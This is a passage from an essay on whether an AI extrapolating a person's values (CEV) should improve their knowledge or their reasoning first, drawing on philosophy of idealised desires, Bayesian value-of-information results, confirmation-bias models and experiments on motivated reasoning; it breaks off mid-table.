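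A person's goals also affect how he should inquire. Whether Fred should spend an hour asking his aunts about mushrooms depends on how much he values the hour and how much he wants to avoid being poisoned. An AI could therefore correct the way he weighs evidence before it knows what he ultimately wants, but it could not determine in the same neutral way which evidence he should look for or when he should stop looking. It could make the choice for him by supplying the facts itself, but it would then be deciding what is relevant to him.

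Defining a more rational self is circular when the person's ends conflict. Fred has a *U* only if something turns his conflicting wishes into a ranking, and a rule about means cannot do that. The philosopher Michael Smith argued, as Sobel notes, that theories which base reasons on desires have no grounds for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. On this view, Fred's wish to be free of hatred does not prevail just because it is a wish about his other wishes, and his hatred may well be stronger. If the AI sides with that wish, it is acting on a view about which parts of Fred have authority, and formal rationality doesn't include that view.

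The AI can still treat Fred's present wishes as provisional ends. It can correct his choice of means, show him where his wishes conflict, and then repeat the process with whatever he now wants. Like Yudkowsky's rounds about wisdom, this avoids circularity but doesn't guarantee a good result.

### What complete information would do to Fred

Several philosophers have argued that giving Fred facts, which has so far looked like the safe part of the extrapolation, is unsafe when taken to its limit. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining people's good by what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. As crazy88 reconstructs it, his argument depends on two claims: a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

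In his later paper, Sobel illustrates this with first kisses. Somebody who wanted a perfect forecast of every first kiss open to them would have to experience each one as a person who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first. Reordering the kisses would not help, because each would have to come first.

One way out is to give Fred amnesia after each life, then return all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. The Fred who remembers them all has a perspective that none of the separate Freds had, and may judge their lives badly. The process might also drive him insane. Stipulating that he stays sane may not work, because anyone who could go through it and stay sane might be too different from Fred to speak for him.

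Sobel's later paper also has a case where order is harmless. An experimenter who wants to find out which ice cream somebody likes best has them cleanse their palate between tastes and varies the order of the flavours. These precautions work because an aftertaste fades, but nothing comparable removes the effect of having raised a child or spent thirty years in a monastery. The order in which Fred gains his knowledge therefore matters most when the knowledge changes him. Sobel's "information" includes such knowledge because it covers what living through an option would be like.

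Rosati opens her article with the same problem, asking how we could compare the loves and hates we would have as "the different persons we would become". According to Norlin, one of her arguments is that the fully informed adviser may need emotional capacities that the person being advised lacks. Somebody who freely tells friends about their faults cannot fully understand the discomfort this causes without feeling some of it. An adviser who feels it will recommend tact, but the blunt person may not care, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order it because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. Her other argument is that it takes one sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathy and another to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer either.

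Sobel similarly argued, in a passage that Murphy quotes, that the limitations which full information removes help shape our capacity to value things. If he and Rosati are right, improving someone's knowledge far enough becomes self-modification. In that case, an AI could not finish improving Fred's knowledge before it started changing his character, because at some point he could not take in more without a change of character.

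The replies mostly limit the scope of this argument. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting theory. For CEV, this suggests a natural place to pause. The AI could tell Fred whatever he can currently understand, then consult him before increasing his capacity to understand.

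Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's ideals belong among their motivations. If so, a Fred who wishes he were gentler has his own reason to listen to a gentler adviser. This reply helps with the Fred who wants to be rid of his hatred, but it helps little with the blunt man, because he has no wish to be tactful.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a condition on how a person acquires a desire. The informed self cannot want Fred to want something irrationally, so there must be a particular way in which Fred could rationally acquire the desire, and that depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to him. On this view, whether a recommendation is reasonable depends partly on how Fred could come to have the desire. If he could come to want something only by learning to feel before hearing the arguments, a procedure that gave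 him the arguments first would miss that desire.

crazy88 and a co-author suggest avoiding the single adviser altogether. Following an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI would simulate many versions of Fred, starting from different times in his life and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament that votes and trades. This gives conflicting advisers a way to settle their differences, and no member has to live every life or undergo amnesia.

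The parliament leaves other problems. No member has experienced all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones it hasn't lived. If most paths lead to madness, most members appointed at random could be mad. The AI might also have obligations to the simulated Freds. The parliament does little about another of Sobel's objections, that selves who have known near perfection might decide the ordinary Fred would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of living with severe brain damage. And the programmers still have to choose which paths get seats, so the question of order remains.

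### Why improve Fred's desires at all

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raised a more basic question, which Sobel answered in 2009. Enoch compared idealising a person's desires to servicing a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a right time that the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the right time, nobody would have this reason to service it. Similarly, if Fred's desires determine what is good for him, it is unclear why anyone should improve them before consulting them. If the improvements instead help him track a good that exists independently of his desires, then his desires don't determine what is good for him.

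crazy88 and the co-author offer a defence of CEV that seems to meet this directly. Philosophers' ideal advisers define what is good for a person, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is only a technique for finding out what is of value to someone, to a reasonable level of accuracy, and it can survive some errors. A contributor to LessWrong made a similar suggestion in *Against utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's 1994 paper, setting out Enoch's objection and then doubting how relevant it was to CEV.

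This defence works well against objections about odd cases. If no adviser can judge every possible first kiss, that is a serious problem for a theory that defines the good, but only a small gap in a practical method. The defence works less well against Enoch, because a method for finding out what is good requires that there be something to find. Anyone who accepts Arbital's companion theory also cannot use the defence freely, because that theory identifies what is right for a person with the result of extrapolating them. The AI's approximation of that result can be wrong, but the ideal extrapolation cannot, and two orders of improvement with different results would amount to two definitions of "right".

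A more modest version requires only that the first AI produce a successor that leaves people with what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". Several extrapolations could meet that requirement, so the programmers would not need to single out one definition of the rational Fred. They would still have to rely on their own present values to recognise a nice place to live.

Sobel answers Enoch without assuming any independent good. He argues that idealisation brings into focus ordinary facts about what each option would be like. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in that sense doesn't want the one she would get. Desires formed on an accurate view are more truly desires for their objects, which gives someone who thinks our good depends on our desires a reason to prefer them. He uses the ice cream test to show that idealisation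 need not be rigged, since the experimenter can run the test without any idea which flavour ought to win.

Enoch was not persuaded. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* repeats his point that theorists who ground value in our responses rarely count all our actual responses, but privilege some of them. I think Sobel's rationale justifies privileging some, but not everything CEV requires. It supports telling the woman about her sweetheart, but doesn't obviously support making her kinder or more like the person she wished to be. Sobel mentions a second rationale, that desires formed in the light of complete and accurate facts are the desires of a more rational person, but sets it aside as less true to what supporters of idealisation have had in mind.

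Better reasoning falls in between. If Sobel is right, the purpose of giving Fred information is to let him see each option as it really is, and facts alone may not achieve that. The woman could read a full and accurate account of her future marriage and explain all of it away. She would then have the facts but still not see the marriage accurately, so the AI would have the same reason to correct her reasoning as it had to give her the facts.

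## What probability theory shows about knowledge without rationality

The woman who explains away an accurate account of her marriage has the evidence but not the belief it supports. "Perfect knowledge" could mean that Fred believes every truth, or that he has all the evidence but still has to work out what to believe.

If Fred believes every truth, he has no false factual beliefs for confirmation bias to protect. He can't convince himself that Steve hurts people, because he already believes that Steve doesn't. He doesn't need to draw inferences, since he already believes every true conclusion. But he could still use his knowledge badly. He might know of forty kind things Steve has done and one unkind thing, and think about the unkind one all day. He might give it far too much weight when he decides how to treat Steve. Or he might know which act would best serve his own ends and do something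 else.

Yudkowsky's procedure, which replaces Fred's beliefs with the AI's beliefs, is meant to give Fred this kind of knowledge. But no human mind could hold every truth, and the AI may have no settled answer to many questions that matter to Fred. It would then have to give him evidence and let him judge. That would leave his bias unchecked, because he would decide which reports deserve a second look, how far to trust each source and what an ambiguous remark meant.

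### Why an ideal reasoner never loses by looking

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in 1967, although Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had reached similar results before him, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

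Good's theorem is that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian. This is someone who assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To see why it holds, let *g*(*a*, *e*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *P*(*e* | *s*) *U*(*a*, *s*), summing over the states *s*. This is how much act *a* contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the evidence turns out to be *e*. The two options are then worth:

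- choosing now: max*ₐ* Σ*ₑ* *g*(*a*, *e*)
- looking first: Σ*ₑ* max*ₐ* *g*(*a*, *e*)

Looking first is worth at least as much as acting without looking, because someone who looks can pick the best act for each result, and he can still ignore the result and do what he would have done anyway. Looking is worth strictly more if some possible result would change which act is best.

Fred is starving and has a mushroom that he thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being poisonous. Eating it has an expected value of 23.5. If he can first ask an aunt who can always tell whether a mushroom is poisonous, and eat it only if she says it is safe, the expected value rises to 0.95 × 30 = 28.5. Her free advice is therefore worth 5.

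Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out what the proof assumes. The agent must choose according to Savage's version of expected utility theory, which separates states of the world from acts. Looking must be free and must not change the facts, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would (the example is Skyrms's). The agent must also be certain that he will revise his beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms shows how this last assumption can fail by imagining a prisoner who has a good reason not to look, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of any result he observes.

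A biased reasoner also fails to revise his beliefs by Bayes' rule, but he usually doesn't expect to fail. Suppose Fred has just eaten, so a safe mushroom is worth only 1 to him and he would leave it alone. His aunt again offers free advice. Fred already thinks the mushroom is probably safe, and with probability *q* he will take a warning that it is poisonous as a joke and eat it anyway. Asking her is now worth 0.95 − 5*q*, which is negative if *q* is above 0.19. At *q* = 0.3, her advice leaves him 0.55 worse off on average, even though it is free and she is infallible. Fred would still gladly accept it, because he is certain he will believe whatever she tells him.

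The theorem has exceptions even for people who update perfectly. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the conclusion is false as stated and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what it reveals about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the player to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. An evidential theorist would refuse a free look inside because he knows he would then take both prizes, which would be a sign that the box was empty. These exceptions matter less for Fred than his misreading, which can spoil ordinary decisions.

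### How endless evidence can entrench a mistake

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) shows that even unlimited evidence need not overcome a bias. It models a reasoner whose only fault is confirmation bias. He starts out thinking two hypotheses equally likely, and receives an endless series of independent signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability *t* (θ in the paper), which is more than a half. Once he favours a hypothesis, he correctly reads every signal that supports it, but with probability *q* he misreads a signal against it as a signal in its favour. He applies Bayes' rule perfectly to what he thinks he saw, unaware that he has misread anything.

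Suppose Fred wants to know whether Steve hurts people. In fact Steve doesn't, but Fred currently thinks he does. The next signal will seem to support this mistake with probability

(1 − *t*) + *qt*.

The 1 − *t* covers signals that really are misleading, and *qt* covers accurate signals that Fred misreads. If the total is more than a half, his false belief tends to grow stronger the longer he watches. The condition is *qt* > *t* − ½, and dividing by *t* gives

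*q* > 1 − 1/(2*t*).

If *q* is no higher than this, Fred always returns to being undecided eventually, and in the end he settles on the truth. If *q* is higher, he may never return to being undecided.

If *t* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.167, so Fred's bias is well above it. Each signal seems to support him with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 when he is wrong and 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72 when he is right. By a standard result about random walks, if each new signal seems to support someone with probability *y* > ½, the probability that a one-signal lead ever disappears is (1 − *y*)/*y*. This is 0.42/0.58 ≈ 0.724 for a mistaken Fred and 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.389 for a correct one.

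Let *W* be the probability that Fred, starting undecided, ends up certain of the wrong answer. His first signal misleads him with probability 0.4. After that he either never gets back to even, with probability 0.276, or gets back and starts again. If his first signal is accurate, he can end up wrong only by first getting back to even. So

*W* = 0.4 × (0.276 + 0.724*W*) + 0.6 × 0.389*W*,

which gives *W* = 0.110/0.477, or about 23 per cent. This fits Rabin and Schrag's own figures for *t* = 0.6, which are 18 per cent when *q* is a quarter and 26 per cent when it is a third. It is worse if Fred starts out with a grudge. If he begins 60 per cent confident that Steve hurts people, the same method gives a 44 per cent chance that he stays wrong for ever.

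| Chance that a signal is accurate (*t*) | Misreading rate above which a mistake can last for ever | Chance of lasting error if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2% |

When evidence is weak, even a slight bias can entrench a mistake, because the threshold approaches zero as *t* approaches a half. This is worrying for CEV because each piece of evidence is probably weak on the questions that matter most to an extrapolated self, such as what kind of life would suit it in fifty years.

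In the model, the order of the evidence can also change Fred's conclusion. Suppose he sees Steve behave badly on one day and well on two. An unbiased observer would reach the same conclusion whatever the order. If the bad day comes last, Fred ends up thinking well of Steve however he interprets that day. If it comes first, there is a 30 per cent chance that he mistakes the next good day for a bad one, and then he still thinks badly of Steve after the third day. The difference lasts because, in the model, he never reconsiders old evidence. Rabin and Schrag doubted that people fully reinterpret the past when they change their minds. So an AI that improved only Fred's knowledge would already have to choose which facts to tell him first.

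Evidence still helps Fred despite his bias. With *t* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, he ends up right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent after a single signal. But he ends up certain in every case, even when he is wrong. Rabin and Schrag consider an employer whose agent can put money in a safe asset or in one of two risky ones, of which one pays a return and the other loses everything. Suppose the safe asset returns 1 for each unit invested and the successful risky one returns 1.2. An agent with no information picks the safe asset and earns 1. An unbiased agent with unlimited free information earns 1.2. Fred, with the same information, puts everything in the risky asset he favours and earns 0.77 × 1.2, or 0.92, on average, so his employer would do better if he had no information.

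Two remedies might help Fred without making him better at interpreting evidence. The first is to tell him about his bias. If he is right about Steve, about 72 per cent of what he sees will seem to confirm his belief, and if he is wrong, about 58 per cent will. Someone who knew these figures and kept a long tally could tell the two cases apart. Here, more knowledge seems to substitute for more rationality, though Fred would need to reason well enough to use the tally, and he might explain away the news that he is biased. An AI could keep the tally for him.

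The other remedy comes from Rabin and Schrag, who suggest that an employer with a thousand signals to interpret might give one to each of a thousand people instead of giving them all to one person, since nobody is biased before forming an opinion. An AI could similarly show each piece of evidence to a separate model of Fred who had seen nothing else, and combine their readings. This would work for evidence that comes in independent pieces, but less well for a long argument, where one has to remember the beginning to understand the end.

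Rabin and Schrag admit that parts of the model are unrealistic. In particular, *q* stays the same however confident the person is, though one might expect people to misread more evidence as they become surer. They also note that some people may overlook contrary evidence instead of misreading it, and they expect the main results to survive either change. But they treat *q* as given, and the mathematics doesn't determine its value for a real person, which might vary by topic from near zero about the weather to near one about his brother.

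### Other ways to mishandle information

People can also depart from Bayes' rule without misreading evidence. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) asked which rules for changing one's mind always make more information at least as good as less. He considered rules that distort the correct conclusion in the same way, whatever evidence led to it. Of these, only Bayes' rule ensures that extra information never hurts and can always help in some decision. Whitmeyer lists Rabin and Schrag's confirmatory bias among the rules that fail.

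His examples show that the direction of the error matters. Suppose an action gains 20 if some hypothesis is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the hypothesis is at least 60 per cent likely. Someone who starts at 50 per cent sees evidence that should raise his confidence to 56 per cent, but he over-reacts and raises it to 62.5. He takes the action and loses almost 2 on average. Without the evidence he would not have acted, so he would have avoided this loss.

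Under-reacting to evidence is safer than over-reacting. Someone who moves only halfway from his old opinion towards the correct one never does worse with information than with none, but he can do worse with more information than with less. Suppose he starts at 50 per cent, and a brief report leaves the hypothesis either certainly false or 75 per cent likely. After a favourable report he moves to 62.5 per cent and acts, which earns him 5 on average over all the possible reports. A fuller report divides the favourable result into a weaker one, which justifies 62.5 per cent, and a stronger one, which justifies 87.5. He ought to act on both, but the weaker one moves him only to 56 per cent, so he doesn't act, and his average falls to 4.58. Giving him every available detail would therefore be a mistake, even though he never over-reacts.

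If the AI asked an over-reacting Fred whether the new facts had helped him, he would sincerely say that they had, so asking would not reveal the mistake. Whitmeyer distinguishes judging a decision by the correct probabilities from judging it by the agent's own. Judged by the agent's own beliefs, some information always looks better than none.

*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) adds that, apart from Bayes' rule itself, only "divisible" rules allow a consistent ranking of information by its value for decisions. Under a divisible rule, it makes no difference whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. Rabin and Schrag's Fred doesn't follow such a rule, since the order of Steve's good and bad days could change Fred's mind.

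Following Bayes' rule more strictly makes Fred more rational only if he has considered the right hypotheses. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives conditions under which a conservative learner, who changes his beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, does better than a strict Bayesian when none of the hypotheses under consideration is correct. Suppose Fred believes that the river floods in either 20 or 80 per cent of years, when the true figure is 60. If he is a strict Bayesian, he becomes certain of 80 per cent, the closer of the two. If he is suitably conservative, he can keep one-third of his confidence in 20 per cent and two-thirds in 80 per cent, which together predict floods in 60 per cent of years.

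Even a nearly correct set of hypotheses may not be enough. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the example of a lone learner who wonders whether to blame herself or her circumstances for what happens to her. Her model of the world is only slightly wrong, but the error can abruptly change what she believes in the long run. Good reasoning therefore depends partly on having the right ideas, which better knowledge could supply. If Fred has never considered that a river might flood in 60 per cent of years, training him to follow Bayes' rule first would only make him more certain of a falsehood.

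### A choice that Fred cannot undo

Rationality without knowledge has a different effect, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Fred is considering a permanent change to his own character. He gains 10 if it suits him and loses 40 if it doesn't. He can first find out for certain whether it would suit him, but he loses 3 by doing so. He can always leave himself as he is.

Making the change at once has an expected value of 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is his confidence that it would suit him. Finding out first has an expected value of 10*p* − 3, because he loses 3 either way and makes the change only if he learns that it would suit him.

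| Fred's confidence | Change at once | Find out first | Leave things alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Suppose Fred's evidence so far justifies 70 per cent confidence in the change. If he reasons well, he finds out more before acting. If confirmation bias has raised his confidence to 95 per cent, acting at once looks better to him. The threshold is 92.5 per cent, where the expected loss from acting blindly equals what he gives up by finding out. The biased Fred has the same evidence as the rational one and chooses correctly given his beliefs. His overconfidence still leaves him worse off by 9 on average, because making the change at once has an expected value of −5, while finding out first has an expected value of 4.

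This favours some improvement in reasoning before any permanent change. A person who judges his own ignorance accurately knows when to ask for more facts, whereas a biased person may not see that he needs any. Finding out the facts also helps more if he interprets them correctly. If Fred misreads bad news as good news 30 per cent of the time, then finding out at 70 per cent confidence is worth 0.4 instead of 4, and if he misreads it more than a third of the time, he would do better not to modify himself.

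Rationality still doesn't make up for the missing knowledge. If the rational Fred couldn't find out whether the change was good, he would refuse it, and 70 times in 100 he would miss something good. If his evidence did justify 95 per cent confidence, he would be right to go ahead, but one time in twenty he would permanently lose 40. The example also assumes that the 10 and the 40 stay fixed. A change of character might alter how Fred values the result, and he would then have to decide whether to judge it by his present values or his later ones.

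### When good reasoners move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people can see the same evidence and end up further apart even though both are reasoning well. An AI that used such divergence as a test for bias would therefore sometimes find bias in good reasoners. The paper uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses and evidence depend on one another, to separate cases in which two people with opposed beliefs should both become surer from cases in which both should become less sure. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the same researchers had found divergence to be relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered.

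Suppose Fred is 60 per cent confident that the deer are in the north valley, and Steve is 40 per cent confident. A scout reports that they are in the north. Fred thinks the scout is right 80 per cent of the time, while Steve thinks he is a liar who is right only 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, Fred's confidence rises to 86 per cent and Steve's falls to 14. Neither has misread anything, but they disagree about the scout. At least one of them is wrong about him, though perhaps not because of faulty reasoning. Learning the scout's true record would remove much of their disagreement, so they need a knowledge improvement.

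People's beliefs can also diverge when they agree completely about what the evidence means. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) describes two people who are unsure whether the best economic policy and the best immigration policy are liberal or conservative. The first gives probability 3/8 to liberal on both, 1/8 to conservative on both, and 1/4 to each mixed combination, so she is 5/8 confident in the liberal answer on each issue. The second has the same probabilities with liberal and conservative swapped, so he is 3/8 confident in the liberal answer on each. Both then learn that the mixed combinations are wrong. The first person's confidence in the liberal answer on each issue rises to 3/4, and the second person's falls to 1/4.

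This kind of divergence can last forever, but only if the evidence can never distinguish the truth from some alternative. If the evidence does identify the truth, Bayesians who started with an open mind about every possibility will converge on it. The two meanings of perfect knowledge therefore differ even for ideal reasoners, since two people with all the evidence and no bias can still disagree permanently if the evidence leaves the question open. If an AI gave two such people every available fact and they still disagreed, it could not conclude that their reasoning was faulty.

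In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) makes the bolder claim that people can rationally foresee the direction in which their own opinions will move. Fred can't foresee this in the scout case, because his possible later opinions average out to the 60 per cent he started with. If the scout had named the south valley, Fred's confidence would have fallen to 27 per cent. Ordinary Bayesian models always require this balance, yet people seem able to predict that a partisan book will move them towards its author's view.

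Dorst attributes this to ambiguous evidence, which a rational person should be unsure how to respond to. In his main example, Haley has a few seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. A fair coin toss has determined whether it can. If she finds the word, she should be certain that it can. If she doesn't, she may have missed something obvious, and she can't be sure how confident she should be.

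Dorst supposes that half the time there is no word, a quarter of the time there is one and she finds it, and a quarter of the time there is one and she misses it. If there is no word, her confidence should fall to a third. If she finds one, it should rise to 1. If she misses one, Dorst argues that it should rise to two-thirds, because the letters look subtly like a word and she should be sensitive to this even if she can't be sure of it. Her average confidence after looking is ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔, or about 58 per cent, up from 50. She can expect her confidence to rise, but she should still want to look, because in every case her new opinion is closer to the truth than her old one.

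A long series of such searches can make Haley almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads. At first she thinks this only 50 per cent likely, yet she can predict with high confidence that she will end up believing it. Dorst has to weaken the standard of rationality to get this result. He lets Haley forget the letters after each search, and requires only that each step be expected to improve her accuracy on the question she cares about. At each step she does what seems best for finding the truth, yet the whole series can lead her away from it. The same could happen to Fred if he approves his own improvements in small steps.

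Dorst interprets confirmation bias in the same way, comparing finding a flaw in a study to finding a word. People look harder for flaws in studies that go against their views, and they are better at finding them there because they have had more practice. In his simulations, agents who always scrutinised whichever study they expected to learn most from ended up polarised. Dorst defends this uneven scrutiny, but not the misreading of evidence in Rabin and Schrag's model. Their agent takes evidence against his view as evidence for it, and Dorst lists the model among those whose changes of belief do not have the value that evidence has for a rational person.

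Two papers make similar distinctions. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) finds that when someone can choose which evidence to look at next, a suitable amount of bias in that choice makes their errors shrink exponentially as the evidence accumulates. It compares this person with someone who has only one source, so some of the benefit may come from being able to choose. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that people who only partly trust their evidence can seem to favour what they already believe. It also finds that this pattern is not equivalent to a tendency to read a mixed pair of studies as support for one side.

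For CEV, these differences affect what the AI should change. Someone who misreads evidence needs to read it better, while someone who distrusts a good source may only need to learn its track record, and someone who scrutinises evidence unevenly may need more time or a colleague with the opposite habits. The theory can't determine which of these people a real Fred is, because each can produce much the same pattern of hardening opinions. In Dorst's word-search experiment, people's opinions about the coins split in the direction he predicted, but the split alone doesn't establish that they responded to the letters as rationally as Haley.

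All these models also assume that there is a right answer, which signals can indicate. They apply directly to the question of whether Steve hurts people. If the question is how much Fred should mind when Steve hurts people, it is much less clear what an accurate signal would be or how often Fred could expect to get one.

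## What experiments show about well-informed people and biased reasoning

The puzzle about order starts from the empirical claim that a biased person may misuse new facts. Yudkowsky made a strong version of this claim in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, an essay he wrote a few years after proposing CEV. He had told his mother that when experts say they are 99 per cent confident, they are right only about 70 per cent of the time, then hastily added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that it was great and she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who learned about overconfidence used it to dismiss expert forecasts, then trusted a long and shaky forecast of his own.

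In response, Yudkowsky tries never to mention overconfidence to an audience before warning them that people attack arguments they dislike and accept the rest without scrutiny. But this rule only changes the order in which people learn these facts, and they can misuse the warning too. When Yudkowsky explained to the same acquaintance how clever arguers defend their prejudices, the man accused him of being a clever arguer the next time they disagreed, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

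### Students who knew more about politics

For evidence beyond anecdotes, Yudkowsky relied on *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), which reports two experiments on political science students at Stony Brook University, with 126 students in the first and 136 in the second. Each student answered six questions about either gun control or affirmative action, then opened eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. Next, the student scored four arguments for and four against the other issue. Students were told to be even-handed because they would have to explain the controversy to others. A 17-question quiz measured their political knowledge, with questions such as what share of Congress can override a president's veto.

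The most knowledgeable third of students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Knowledgeable students, and those with strong views, also spent four to seven seconds longer on an argument they disagreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts, and what the students wrote about opposing arguments was almost all attacks. The most knowledgeable students were the most one-sided. Taber and Lodge call this the sophistication effect and think it happens because people who know more have more material for attacking opposing arguments.

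They also compared each student's attitude before and after each task. In the table below, a figure above 1 means supporters and opponents moved further apart, and a figure below 1 means they moved closer together.

| Task and issue | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring arguments, affirmative action | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Scoring arguments, gun control | 0.76 | 1.15 |
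| Choosing arguments, affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| Choosing arguments, gun control | 1.04 | 1.22 |

The figures in the right-hand column are always higher, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each figure comes from about 40 students, and both gun control results for the knowledgeable third are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In the first row, the students who knew least moved apart almost as much as those who knew most. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students were also just as biased as the most knowledgeable when they scored arguments about gun control.

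Taber and Lodge compared students who already knew a lot about politics with students who didn't, rather than teaching anyone. The more knowledgeable students may also have cared more about winning political arguments, so teaching the others how a veto works might not have made them any more biased. The quiz also tested much less than the perfect knowledge an AI might give Fred, since a student can know every rule of Congress without knowing whether gun laws save lives.

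Taber and Lodge admit that someone could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. A person who has thought hard about an issue has some reason to trust their own conclusion over a pressure group's leaflet. Because there were no agreed correct scores for the arguments, we can't tell from the experiments how much of this trust was excessive.

In an older and more famous experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave two invented studies to 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against. One study suggested that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, and afterwards said that its views had become stronger. The experiment's weakness, according to Taber and Lodge, is that the researchers relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed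 and didn't compare attitudes measured before and after. Many later researchers who made that comparison didn't find that the two sides had moved apart.

### Whether contrary facts backfire

The strongest form of the claim that knowledge increases bias predicts that people who read evidence against their view will come to hold it more firmly, which political scientists call backlash. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for it in three experiments that randomly assigned people to different information. The first, run soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, showed a representative sample of 2,122 Americans invented research for or against gun control, or no research. The second used videos about the minimum wage. The third reused the death penalty studies from 1979 and added new versions so that some people read two reports on the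 same side.

Of 24 average effects, 23 were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. In the gun control experiment, most effects were close to zero. In the clearest one, evidence that gun laws don't work reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them, which is the opposite of backlash. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected several participant counts and estimates without changing any conclusion. Guess and Coppock also describe a project that repeated an earlier backlash experiment in 36 versions and found backlash in only one. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* reports more replications and reanalyses of persuasion experiments.

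Guess and Coppock point out that averages can hide a few people whose views do move away from the evidence. They add that people outside an experiment may avoid unwelcome information, as Taber and Lodge's students did when they could choose. A model of Fred could not avoid evidence that an AI showed it directly.

These results don't rule out a harmful bias. Suppose Fred misreads contrary evidence with probability *q*, as in Rabin and Schrag's model. Each piece of contrary evidence then moves him 1 − 2*q* steps the right way on average, which is positive whenever *q* is below a half. He could therefore pass Guess and Coppock's test with a bias large enough to make a mistake permanent.

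The death penalty experiment also measured what people believe separately from what they favour. Guess and Coppock compared the effect of two reports saying that executions deter crime with the effect of two saying the opposite. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence differed by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty differed by 0.68 points among supporters but, on the corrected figures, by only 0.23 among opponents.

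The opponents accepted the evidence about as readily as the supporters did, but it barely changed what they wanted. They may have been protecting their position, or they may equally have thought that the state shouldn't kill people even if doing so prevents crime, in which case there was no error to correct. Opinions on the death penalty are about the closest these experiments come to people's values, and they are still far from what someone would want for the whole future of the world.

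Facts can also shift beliefs that people hold much more stubbornly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had a short written conversation with an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Conspiracy believers have a reputation for explaining everything away, yet these participants responded to facts that addressed their own reasons.

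This is encouraging for the idea that an AI should improve Fred's knowledge first. But the AI model in the experiment did some of the participants' reasoning for them. It picked the relevant facts, explained how they bore on each person's argument and answered objections. The average participant also kept most of their confidence after the conversation.

### Whether better reasoners are more biased

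Taber and Lodge measured what people knew. Skill in reasoning may also serve bias, which would be more troubling, because making Fred a better reasoner first could then leave him worse off. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this possibility on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully, and then asked each person to interpret the results of an invented study.

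For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about banning concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the handgun version with these figures:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
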